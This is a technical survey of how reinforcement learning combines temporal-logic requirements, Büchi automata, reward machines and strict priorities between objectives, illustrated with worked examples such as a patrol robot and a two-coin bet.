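# Combining temporal-logic requirements, rewards and priorities in reinforcement learning

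## Background: decision processes, temporal logic and automata

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for its actions, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Formal verification checks whether hardware and software behave as their designers intended, where those intentions are written as logical formulas about an entire course of behaviour. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have combined the two fields so that a designer can give a learning agent a formula to satisfy, a reward to maximise, and an order of priority between them.

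A patrol robot shows why someone might want both temporal-logic requirements and rewards. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, where an electrical wire hangs across the route from room A to room B. The robot can try to fix the wire, at a 1-in-5 risk of wrecking itself, or take a longer route. Its owner might want it to keep returning to all four rooms, leave the wire alone and save energy.

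Returning to the rooms and avoiding the wire are requirements, which a complete history of the robot's behaviour either meets or fails. A robot that visits room C a thousand times and then never again has failed, and so has one that touches the wire once in ten years. Energy use has no pass-or-fail threshold. The owner wants it low, so nine watt-hours per round is better than ten.

The literature calls requirements "qualitative" objectives and rewards "quantitative" ones, but Hahn and colleagues warn that these terms can mislead. When outcomes are uncertain, the robot often can't guarantee that it will meet a requirement, so it has to maximise the probability of meeting it, which is a quantity. An objective about reward can also be a yes-or-no condition, such as collecting more than a given amount.

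### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as having six parts: a finite set S of states, an initial state s₀, a finite set A of actions, a transition function T, a set of atomic propositions and a labelling function L. T(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and it depends only on s and a, not on earlier states or actions. Atomic propositions are basic facts such as "the robot is in room A", and L(s) is the set of those that hold in s. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, and the labels of its states form an infinite sequence of observations.

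A policy determines the agent's next action. In general, this choice can depend on the entire past and can be random. A positional policy assigns one fixed action to each state. Finite-memory policies lie between these extremes. They have a finite set of memory states, a rule for updating the memory after each observation, and a rule for choosing an action based on the current state and memory.

Rewards enter as a function ρ that attaches a number to each transition. An infinite run yields infinitely many rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and there are two common ways to boil them down to one figure. The discounted reward of a policy is the expected value of r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1. The average reward is the expected reward per step over the first N steps, as N goes to infinity. (Where that limit does not exist, the definition takes the lower limit.)

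Discounted and average reward can rank policies in opposite ways. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give a small MDP in which the agent starts in s₀ and earns 1 for each step in s₁. Action a₁ leads to s₁ or to a dead end, with equal probability. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for s₁ with a small probability ε at each step. With discount factor λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a₁ has a discounted reward of 4.5 and a₂ only about 0.74, because most of the reward from a₂ comes late and is heavily discounted. The average rewards are 0.5 for a₁ and 1 for a₂, since the wait eventually ends and does not affect the long-run average. The requirement "eventually reach s₁" gives the same ranking as average reward, since a₂ meets it with probability 1 and a₁ with probability 0.5.

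### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating requirements on infinite runs. It combines atomic propositions with the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with operators that refer to time.

| Formula | Plain reading | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | G ¬wire: it never touches the wire |
| F p | eventually p | F A: at some point it is in room A |
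| X p | p at the next step | X A: one step from now it is in room A |
| p U q | p until q, and q does come | ¬B U A: it reaches room A, and stays out of room B until then |
| GF p | p infinitely often | GF A: it keeps returning to room A |
| FG p | from some point on, p for ever | FG A: it ends up in room A for good |

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F p abbreviates true U p, and G p abbreviates ¬F ¬p. GF and FG mean different things. A robot that shuttles between A and B forever satisfies GF A, because it always returns to A, but fails FG A, because it never stays there. The patrol robot's two requirements together are GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C ∧ GF D ∧ G ¬wire.

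*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses both patterns in a traffic example. The controller for two signalised intersections had to keep the queues on two links at 30 vehicles or fewer from some point on (FG). On the two crossing links, it only had to bring each queue down to 10 or fewer again and again (GF).

A temporal-logic formula refers to labels rather than states. Bansal points out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that a logical requirement is just a set of desirable label sequences, so it applies to any environment that uses the same labels, while a reward function makes sense only for MDPs with the same states and actions. For example, "keep returning to room A" can be reused in a different building that has a room labelled A, even though a table of rewards for the first building's grid cells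 would have to be replaced.

Computer scientists also classify requirements by how a run can fail them. A run that violates a safety requirement, such as "never touch the wire", does so at a definite moment, after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. A liveness requirement has no such moment, because every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. "Keep returning to room A" is a liveness requirement, since a robot that has ignored the room for a year may still start visiting it tomorrow. The patrol formula combines both kinds of requirement and belongs to neither class. A learner can observe a safety violation, but no finite stretch of experience can show whether a run satisfies or violates a GF requirement.

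### Büchi automata

An automaton represents a formula in a form that an agent can follow step by step. A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states, an initial state, and transitions that it takes as it reads the labels of a run in order. Some transitions are accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

Two states are enough for "visit A and B infinitely often" (GF A ∧ GF B). The automaton starts in the state "A next" and stays there until the robot is in room A. It then reads the label A and moves to "B next", where it stays until it reads B and returns to "A next". This return is the only accepting transition. If the robot visits both rooms infinitely often, the automaton takes this transition infinitely often and accepts. If the robot stops visiting one of the rooms, the automaton eventually stays forever in the state for that room and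 takes no further accepting transition. Extra visits to B while the automaton is in "A next" make no difference, because acceptance depends only on whether the robot visits both rooms infinitely often.

The automaton for the full patrol formula needs a ring of four such states, one per room, plus a fifth state that it enters as soon as the robot touches the wire. The automaton can never leave this fifth state, which has no accepting transitions, so the violation is permanent.

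Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but Büchi automata can also express requirements that LTL cannot, such as p holding at every second step, whatever happens in between. The requirements that Büchi automata can express are called ω-regular, where ω stands for the infinite length of the runs.

### The product, and where memory comes from

The product runs the MDP and the automaton in parallel. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with probability T(s, a)(s′), and the automaton moves from q to q′ according to the label of s. A product transition is accepting if the corresponding automaton transition is accepting.

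Take a world of three cells in a row: room A, a hallway and room B. The robot can go left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. No positional policy in this world satisfies GF A ∧ GF B, because a robot that always turns the same way in the hallway never gets to both rooms again and again. The product with the two-state automaton has six states, and on those six states a positional policy does the job:

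| Product state | Robot's action | Automaton's move |
|---|---|---|
| hallway, A next | left | none |
| room A, A next | right | to "B next" |
| room A, B next | right | none |
| hallway, B next | right | none |
| room B, B next | left | to "A next" (accepting) |
| room B, A next | left | none |

On the product each state has one fixed action. In the world, the robot in the hallway turns sometimes left and sometimes right, depending on a single remembered bit. The positional policy on the product is therefore a finite-memory policy in the world: the automaton's states serve as the memory, its transitions as the update rule, and the table as the rule for choosing actions. (A robot that tossed a coin in the hallway would also visit both rooms for ever with probability 1, only with many wasted trips.)

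Sadigh and colleagues observed the same thing in a learned policy. Their agent moved on a 5 × 5 grid and had to visit regions A and B infinitely often while avoiding region C. The policy was deterministic on the product, but it could prescribe different actions in the same cell, depending on the automaton's state.

The drawback of the product is its size. That grid of 25 cells became a product of 150 states, and the traffic model of 320 states, combined with an automaton of 37, became a product of 11,840. A learner can reduce this problem by tracking the states of the decision process and the automaton separately and combining them as it goes, as *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) does. The learner then builds only the parts of the product that it visits.

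### End components

Whether a run takes accepting transitions infinitely often depends on the entire infinite run, but end components reduce computing the satisfaction probability to a finite problem. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that none of these actions can lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from every state in the set to every other. It is accepting if it contains an accepting transition.

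We now add a charging dock to the three-cell world and start the robot there. The only way out leads past the dangling wire. The robot reaches the hallway with probability 4/5 and breaks down permanently with probability 1/5. In the product, the six corridor states form an accepting end component. The broken state forms an end component with no accepting transition. The pair "room A, B next" also forms an end component, because the robot can stay there by repeatedly driving into the left-hand wall. An end component is a place where the agent *can* stay, whether or not staying is sensible. The dock lies in no end component, since the robot cannot return to it.

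Under any policy, a run repeats some state-action pairs infinitely often. If one of these pairs has a positive probability of leading to a state s′, then with probability 1 the run visits s′ infinitely often. The repeated pairs therefore never lead outside their own set, and the run keeps moving among them, so they form an end component. Thus every run settles in some end component with probability 1, and it can be accepting only if that component contains an accepting transition. Conversely, an agent inside an accepting end component can reach an accepting transition again and again without risk of leaving. The highest achievable satisfaction probability therefore equals the highest achievable probability of reaching an accepting end component and staying in it.

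When the MDP is known, this gives an algorithm. The version in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* first deletes every product state from which the agent cannot reach an accepting transition. It then deletes every action that might lead to a deleted state, and every state with no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The agent can meet the requirement with probability 1 from every remaining state. In the example, the algorithm deletes the broken state first, then the dock, because the dock's only action might lead to the broken state. The corridor remains.

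A linear program supplies the probabilities for the deleted states. It gives each deleted state q a variable p(q) ≥ 0 and demands, for every action a,

p(q) ≥ Σ T(q, a)(q′) · p(q′) + Σ T(q, a)(q′),

where the first sum runs over the deleted states q′ and the second over the survivors. Subject to these inequalities it minimises the sum of all the p(q). For the broken state the constraint says only p ≥ p, which any number satisfies, and the minimisation is what forces the value down to 0. The dock then gets 4/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 0 = 0.8.

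### Automata that are good for MDPs

In each state of the automaton for GF A ∧ GF B, each label allows exactly one transition. Such deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every ω-regular requirement, and FG A is a standard example. A nondeterministic automaton can express it with two states. In the initial state it ignores all labels, and at any time it may jump to the second state, where it can read only the label A and every transition is accepting. The jump is a guess that the robot will never leave room A again. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance.

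In the product, the agent makes the automaton's nondeterministic choices, so each action is a pair (a, q′) of a move in the world and a move of the automaton. The definition of acceptance allows these choices to depend on the whole future, but the agent knows only the past. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but has to guess each letter in advance. If the world produces the letters by fair coin tosses, every run meets the requirement, so the true satisfaction probability is 1. An agent on the product guesses the first n letters correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its probability of acceptance is 0.

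The product's value never exceeds the true value. An automaton is good for MDPs if the two values are equal in every finite MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) gives the intuition that the automaton's choices must not stop the player from maximising the probability of an accepting run. The automaton for FG A is good for MDPs because a run that satisfies FG A settles, with probability 1, in an end component where A always holds, and the agent can wait until it is inside such a component before it makes the jump.

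Every ω-regular requirement has a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton, so using only these automata loses no expressive power. It also saves computation. For MDPs whose transition probabilities are only known to lie in intervals, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the states from which a requirement holds with probability 1 takes time exponential in the size of an ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automaton, but polynomial in the size of a good-for-MDPs one.

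Some of the automata that qualify suit learning better than others. Limit-deterministic automata, the best-known class, are deterministic after their first accepting transition. The usual constructions allow very many jumps into the deterministic part, and a wrong jump may be irreversible. An algorithm given the MDP can find the right jump directly by working backwards from the accepting transitions, but a learner has to find it by trial and error. Hahn and colleagues therefore constructed "slim" automata, which have at most two successors at each step. Their experiments suggest that learning goes better when an automaton offers fewer wrong choices and lets the agent correct them later.

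### Reward machines

The memory problem also affects rewards. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider the task of going from a place s to a place t and back. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express this task, because whether a step is progress or a mistake depends on whether the agent has already reached t.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a finite automaton that outputs rewards. A reward machine has a finite set of states, an initial state, transitions that it takes as it reads labels, and a numerical reward on each transition. The two-state automaton for rooms A and B becomes a reward machine if its return from "B next" to "A next" gives a reward of 1 and its other transitions give 0. The agent then receives 1 for each completed round. Toro Icarte and colleagues also wanted to speed up learning. They argue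 that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent may as well have access to the program and exploit its structure.

The product of an MDP and a reward machine has the same form as before, with rewards on its transitions. Under either discounted or average reward, this product has an optimal positional policy, which translates into a finite-memory policy on the original MDP.

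Reward machines and Büchi automata look almost identical, but they evaluate runs differently. A reward machine scores a run by the sum or average of its rewards. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it passes through accepting states or transitions infinitely often, no matter how late the first visit is or how long the gaps between visits are. Ordinary rewards cannot always replace this condition. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that for some MDP and some ω-regular requirement, no reward function on states and actions makes every policy with the best average reward also maximise the satisfaction probability.

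### Origins

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. In 1985 Moshe Vardi noted that Büchi automata with a limited form of nondeterminism suffice for probabilistic model checking, which computes satisfaction probabilities for systems whose transition probabilities are known. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis followed in 1988 with the limit-deterministic automata that suit MDPs. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues derived rewards from an automaton and used them to train an agent in an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. Later papers credit them with starting "model-free" learning from LTL, although their algorithm estimated the transition probabilities from counts of observed transitions. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does not need such estimates.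 Its agent uses only rewards to learn a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability.

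## What makes a requirement hard and one objective prior to another

The owner of the patrol robot must still decide how strictly the robot must meet each requirement, for instance whether a one-in-a-million chance of touching the wire is acceptable. The owner must also decide how much of one objective the robot may give up to do better on another.

### Four strengths of a requirement

The strictest demand is that a policy meet a requirement surely, meaning that every run the policy can produce satisfies it. A policy meets a requirement almost surely if a run satisfies it with probability 1.

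Suppose an agent flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the requirement is "eventually heads". The chance of getting tails on all of the first n flips is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the policy meets the requirement almost surely. It doesn't meet the requirement surely, because an endless run of tails is possible, even though it has probability 0. If the agent could also turn the coin over by hand, it could meet the requirement surely by flipping up to ten times and then turning the coin over if it still showed tails.

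Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, note that sure requirements do not depend on the exact transition probabilities. One can analyse them by replacing chance with an adversary who picks every outcome. If a coin is tossed repeatedly, the adversary can pick tails every time, so heads is not guaranteed.

A safety requirement that holds almost surely also holds surely, because a violation takes only finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of steps that can happen has a positive probability. A policy that touches the wire with probability 0 therefore has no run that touches it. Only requirements with a liveness part, such as "eventually heads", can hold almost surely without holding surely.

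Two weaker kinds of requirement allow for failure. A designer can require a policy to satisfy the specification with the highest probability that any policy achieves, or with probability at least p.

The differences matter most when the agent cannot meet the requirement in full. For example, the robot that starts at the charging dock can keep visiting both rooms forever with a probability of at most 0.8. If the designer imposes "almost surely" or "with probability at least 0.9" as a constraint, no policy satisfies it. If the designer makes the requirement the top priority instead, the robot succeeds with probability 0.8, and lower-priority objectives determine which of the policies that achieve 0.8 it follows.

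Which of these is better depends on the situation. If no policy reaches 0.9, an engineer who discovers this during design can move the wire, but a robot already at the dock still has to act. Thresholds are also awkward in reinforcement learning because the transition probabilities are unknown, so the learner cannot determine in advance whether any policy reaches the threshold.

### Five ways to combine objectives

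Hahn and colleagues illustrate conflicting objectives with a "double bet" on two coins. The first coin lands heads with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. The agent either chooses how many times to flip both coins together, up to four, or sets both to heads by hand. Its objectives are that the first coin never shows heads (G ¬h₁) and that the second shows heads at some point (F h₂). With n flips, the agent achieves the first objective with probability (11/12)ⁿ and the second with probability 1 − (3/4)ⁿ.

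| Agent's choice | First coin never heads | Second coin eventually heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 flips | 1 | 0 |
| 1 flip | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| 2 flips | 0.840 | 0.438 |
| 3 flips | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| 4 flips | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| set both to heads | 0 | 1 |

Each step down the table helps the second objective and hurts the first, so the agent needs a rule for choosing a row.

With a weighted sum, the agent maximises a times the first objective plus 1 − a times the second, where a is between 0 and 1. After n flips, one more flip lowers the first objective by (11/12)ⁿ/12 and raises the second by (3/4)ⁿ/4. The first flip therefore raises the total if a is below 0.75, the second if a is below about 0.711, the third below about 0.668 and the fourth below about 0.622. If a is below about 0.309, the agent sets both coins to heads.

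The designer can choose from the Pareto curve, which contains every achievable pair of probabilities in which neither can be raised without lowering the other. All six rows lie on the curve. So do the straight lines between neighbouring rows, because the agent can choose between two rows at random. Hahn and colleagues traced the curve by training a learner with many different values of a.

With a threshold constraint, the agent maximises one objective while keeping the other above a set minimum. If the first probability has to be at least 0.75, the best row is three flips, which gives the second objective 0.578. An agent can do better by randomising: if it flips three times with probability 0.684 and four times otherwise, the first probability falls to exactly 0.75 and the second rises to 0.611.

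Lexicographic order gives strict priority to higher-ranked objectives, so the better of two policies is the one that does better on the highest-ranked objective on which they differ. If the first objective has priority, the agent never flips, because every flip lowers that objective's probability, and the second objective gets exactly zero. This holds even if the first coin lands heads only once in a billion flips. If the second objective has priority, the agent sets both coins to heads and the first objective gets zero.

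Lexicographic order with thresholds is less extreme. A higher objective counts only up to its threshold, so all policies that reach the threshold tie on it and the next objective decides. With a threshold of 0.75 for the first coin, the agent mixes three and four flips, just as it does under the constraint. The two rules come apart when the threshold is out of reach. The robot at the dock, given a threshold of 0.9, would then aim for 0.8 instead of having no policy at all. (Some algorithms for ordinary rewards tolerate near-ties instead, measured from the best achievable value.)

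Hahn and colleagues also use a robot on a 4 × 7 grid to show how much the order of objectives can matter. The robot picks a direction and moves two steps with probability p and one step otherwise, so it sometimes lands on a dangerous field by accident. Its objectives, in order, are to keep visiting either fields 1 and 2 or fields 3 and 4, to avoid danger, and to reach a charging field at some point. With p = 1/2, it achieves them with probabilities 1, 0.75 and 0.25. If avoiding danger comes first, the robot is certain to stay safe but keeps up its visits with probability only 0.5. If the visits come first and the other two objectives share second place with equal weights, the probabilities for visits, safety and charging are 1, 0.5 and 1.

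The 0.25 in the first of these results arises because the robot goes to the charger only if it has already entered a dangerous field. One violation fails the safety requirement for the whole run, so further violations make no difference to that requirement, and the robot turns to its third objective. A designer who prefers one violation to a hundred has to specify that separately, for example with a reward that counts violations.

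### Strict priority alongside a sure requirement

Strict priority can also run into trouble when it has to respect a sure requirement. Berthon and colleagues describe a game show in which a contestant can win a bike, a surfboard or both. The contestant first chooses one of two pairs of dice, and then rolls either die from that pair:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| pair 1, red | 3 × roll again, 2 × bike, 1 × both |
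| pair 1, green | 6 × board |
| pair 2, red | 3 × roll again, 2 × board, 1 × both |
| pair 2, green | 2 × bike, 2 × board, 2 × both |

Since the show is on live television, the contestant has to set a maximum number of red rolls in advance. This makes ending the game a sure requirement.

If the bike has priority, the contestant should take the first pair and keep rolling the red die. If the contestant rolls the red die up to N times, then the green die if needed, the probability of winning the bike is 1 − 1/2ᴺ. Raising N always increases this probability but never brings it to 1, so there is no best policy.

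If the board has priority, a best policy does exist. The contestant takes the first pair and rolls the green die at once, which is certain to win the board but never wins the bike. If the contestant instead took the second pair, allowed ten red rolls and then rolled the green die, the probability of winning the board would be 0.9997 and the probability of winning the bike would be about 1/3. Under strict priority, the contestant gives up this chance of winning the bike to avoid lowering the probability of winning the board by 0.0003.

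Strict inequalities avoid the problem. Berthon and colleagues prove that if the agent wants each prize with a probability *greater* than some threshold, adding the sure requirement doesn't stop it from exceeding any thresholds it could otherwise exceed. A policy that exceeds all the thresholds already does so within a large but fixed number of steps. The agent can follow that policy for those steps and then switch permanently to one that meets the requirement surely. The proof assumes that the agent can meet the requirement surely from every state, that winning a prize ends the game, and that the requirement concerns only what happens infinitely often, so the first phase cannot violate it.

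### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory gives a precise account of what is unusual about strict priority. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of some numerical utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
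- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Lexicographic order satisfies the first three axioms but violates continuity, as three outcomes of the double bet show. In A, the first coin never shows heads and the second does. In B, neither coin shows heads. In C, both do. An agent that gives the first coin strict priority ranks A above B and B above C. Given a choice between B for certain and a lottery between A and C, the agent prefers B if the lottery has any chance of C, however small, because that chance puts the first objective at risk. If the lottery has no chance of C, it is the same as A, and the agent prefers it to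 B. Continuity requires some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B, and there is none.

So no numerical utility can represent these preferences. A utility u with u(A) > u(B) > u(C) would have a break-even point at the probability p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)), and these preferences have none. The sum of a single reward over a run is a utility of this kind, so no single reward can represent strict priority either. In 1953 Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and extended the theorem to utilities with several dimensions.

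In a particular environment, a single reward can still make the right policy optimal. Any weight a above 0.75 makes the agent in the double bet leave the coins alone, and learning algorithms for strictly ordered requirements rely on weights that are large enough in this sense. But the weight needed depends on the environment, and no single weight works for every possible coin. If the first coin landed heads only once in 1,200 flips, a would have to exceed 300/301.

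### What a single reward can express

This bears on a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which preferences the hypothesis covers. It starts from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The four axioms above guarantee a utility for histories, and one can define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but that reward may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, needs a fifth axiom.

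The fifth axiom concerns what happens when the same first step t comes before two different histories A and B. Adding t has to multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r represents them through the rule u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where γ(t) is a discount factor that may differ from step to step. The theorem covers discounted reward, average reward and tasks that end.

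Tasks that need memory violate the fifth axiom. One example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proves that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks and gives efficient algorithms for identifying them. In an environment with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state, but either pairing is acceptable. The better action in the second state then depends on what the agent did in the first. The first step can therefore reverse the preference between two continuations, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

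Adding the earlier choice to the state solves this problem, as the product does for temporal requirements. But memory does not help with strict priority, because continuity fails even in the double bet, which involves a single decision and nothing to remember.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that a constraint with a threshold violates independence as well as continuity. The double bet is another example. Suppose again that the first probability has to be at least 0.75. Three flips then beat four, because four flips break the constraint. If each option is mixed half and half with not flipping at all, the mixture with three flips gives first and second probabilities of 0.885 and 0.289, and the mixture with four gives 0.853 and 0.342. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, because not flipping keeps the first coin safe and so offsets the added risk of four flips. The mixture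 with four flips is therefore better, which reverses the original preference.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leans towards the view that the reward hypothesis is too narrow, rather than that something is wrong with strict priorities and hard constraints. It points out that accepting the hypothesis means encoding only goals that rule out incomparability and incommensurability. Strict priority is a mild case of incommensurability. The agent can compare any two policies, but there is no rate at which it would trade one objective for the other.

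Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which tasks a Markov reward can express when the environment and the discount factor are fixed. If expressing a task only means making a desired policy optimal, a Markov reward can express any task whose desired policy is positional. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank *all* policies in the same order as the task does. They require this because learners in complex environments rarely find the optimum, so the reward also has to compare the imperfect policies that learners do find.

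The double bet shows the difference between the two readings. With a = 0.9, not flipping is optimal under both strict priority and the weighted sum, but the two rank some worse policies differently. One such policy sets both coins to heads with probability 0.29 and otherwise does nothing, which gives 0.71 for the first objective and 0.29 for the second. Another flips four times, which gives 0.706 and 0.684. Strict priority ranks the first policy higher, but the second has the larger weighted sum, 0.704 against 0.668. A larger a would correct the ranking of this pair, but the weighted sum would still misrank some pairs that are closer together on the first objective.

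Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward can express a combination of several discounted rewards in this stronger sense, then so can a weighted sum of those rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A single reward therefore cannot express lexicographic order in this sense, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always rank policies identically. Nor can it express maximising the worst-off reward, counting how many rewards reach their thresholds, or a constraint that falls back on maximising the constrained reward when it is below the threshold. The last of these matches lexicographic order with a threshold, except that it does not break exact ties below the threshold.

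Their second result is about risk. Someone might prefer a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. For discount factors of at least 0.5, Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. A Markov reward therefore cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already received, which the current state may not record. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward can exist in a particular environment, such as one shaped like a tree.

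Skalse and Abate call the third kind of task "modal". It concerns what the agent *could* do, as in "always be able to return to the start", which an agent can satisfy without ever going back. In any given environment, some ordinary reward expresses the task, for instance one that penalises every state from which the agent cannot return. But someone has to identify those states first, and they differ between environments. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in all environments, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. LTL cannot express modal tasks either, since its formulas describe only what happens in a run. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic can describe what is possible.

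Agents can still learn such tasks. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that learn with strict priorities, constraints or risk aversion. These algorithms keep the objectives separate instead of adding them up in advance.

### Computing the trade-offs in a known MDP

If the designer knows the MDP, an algorithm can compute which combinations of satisfaction probabilities are possible. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) examines whether a single policy can satisfy several ω-regular requirements φ₁, …, φₖ, each φᵢ with probability at least a given threshold rᵢ.

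Such a policy may need both memory and randomness. Suppose a robot in room A can stay there or leave through a one-way door to room B. The designer wants the robot to have a positive probability of visiting A infinitely often and a positive probability of visiting B infinitely often. Without randomness, the robot either leaves at some point or stays forever, so one of these probabilities is zero. If it has no memory and tosses a coin at every step, it eventually leaves with probability 1, so it can't visit A infinitely often with positive probability. The robot can meet both requirements by tossing a coin once, remembering the result, and leaving only if the coin lands heads.

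The algorithm of Etessami and colleagues first builds the product of the MDP with an automaton for each requirement. For each set R of requirements, it finds states from which the agent can satisfy everything in R with probability 1. It then adds a final state for R, which the agent can enter from any of those states. Satisfying φᵢ then amounts to reaching a final state whose set includes φᵢ.

A linear program solves this simpler problem. It has a variable y(s, a) ≥ 0 for the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. For every state s that is not final, it requires

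Σ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ T(s′, a′)(s) · y(s′, a′),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s, the first sum runs over the actions in s, and the second runs over all pairs of a non-final state s′ and an action a′. In words, the agent leaves s as often as it starts there or arrives there. The probability of ending up in a final state is the expected number of arrivals, which is also a sum of the y's with fixed coefficients. Each threshold rᵢ is therefore one more linear inequality. From a solution one can read off a policy: in state s, take action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of all the y's for s.

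This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and, for LTL formulas, doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, which is no worse than the worst case for a single formula. Computing the exact Pareto curve is harder. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states and only two target states in which the number of corners on the curve grows faster than any polynomial in n. Their approximation method runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. It finds a set of achievable points such that every achievable combination is at most 1 + ε times some point in the set, in every coordinate.

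*Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) added expected total rewards. Its method can maximise or minimise one objective subject to thresholds on the others, and reports when no policy meets the thresholds. In the paper's running example, a machine has to complete two jobs. Doing a job slowly takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy. Doing it fast takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy, but fails with probability 0.1, in which case the machine has to try again. If the machine has to finish almost surely and use at most 20 units of energy in expectation, it has to do both jobs slowly, which takes 6 units of time. No policy can meet an energy limit below 20.

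With a budget of 30, the expected time falls to 49/11, or about 4.45. The machine attempts the first job fast with probability 5/6 and slowly with probability 1/6, and does the second job slowly. It must randomise to achieve this. A machine that never randomises and tries at least one job fast uses at least 31 units of energy on average, which is over the budget, so without randomising it would have to do both jobs slowly and take 6 units of time.

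Forejt and colleagues also applied the method to a model of an IBM disk drive, computing the lowest power consumption for given limits on the expected queue length and expected number of lost requests. The model checker PRISM offers this linear-programming method and a second one that solves a series of simpler problems by repeated approximation.

Combining rewards with probability thresholds creates a loophole. Suppose an agent chooses once between two endless loops. One earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other earns nothing, but the requirement forbids the rewarding loop. If the requirement must hold with probability at least 0.999, the agent can still enter the forbidden loop with probability 0.001, which makes its expected total reward infinite. The same is true for any other threshold below 1. Forejt and colleagues therefore accept a problem only if the rewards that the agent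 should make large have a finite upper limit across all policies that meet the probability thresholds.

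## Turning a temporal requirement into a reward

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a numerical reward. Q-learning, which many of the experiments on this subject use, keeps an estimate of the future reward for every state and action and corrects it after each step. To train such an algorithm on a requirement, a designer has to turn the requirement into rewards without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. The obvious way is to reward the agent whenever the Büchi automaton takes an accepting transition. The patrol robot would then receive a reward for each completed round.

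### Why paying for each round fails

The office patrol is a counterexample. To avoid the wire, the robot has to go from A to B through D and C, then retrace its steps. Repairing the wire carries a 1-in-5 risk that the robot won't survive, but if it does, it can go round the four rooms in a short loop. Hahn and colleagues point out that a reward per round favours the repair, because the shorter loop earns enough extra reward to offset the risk.

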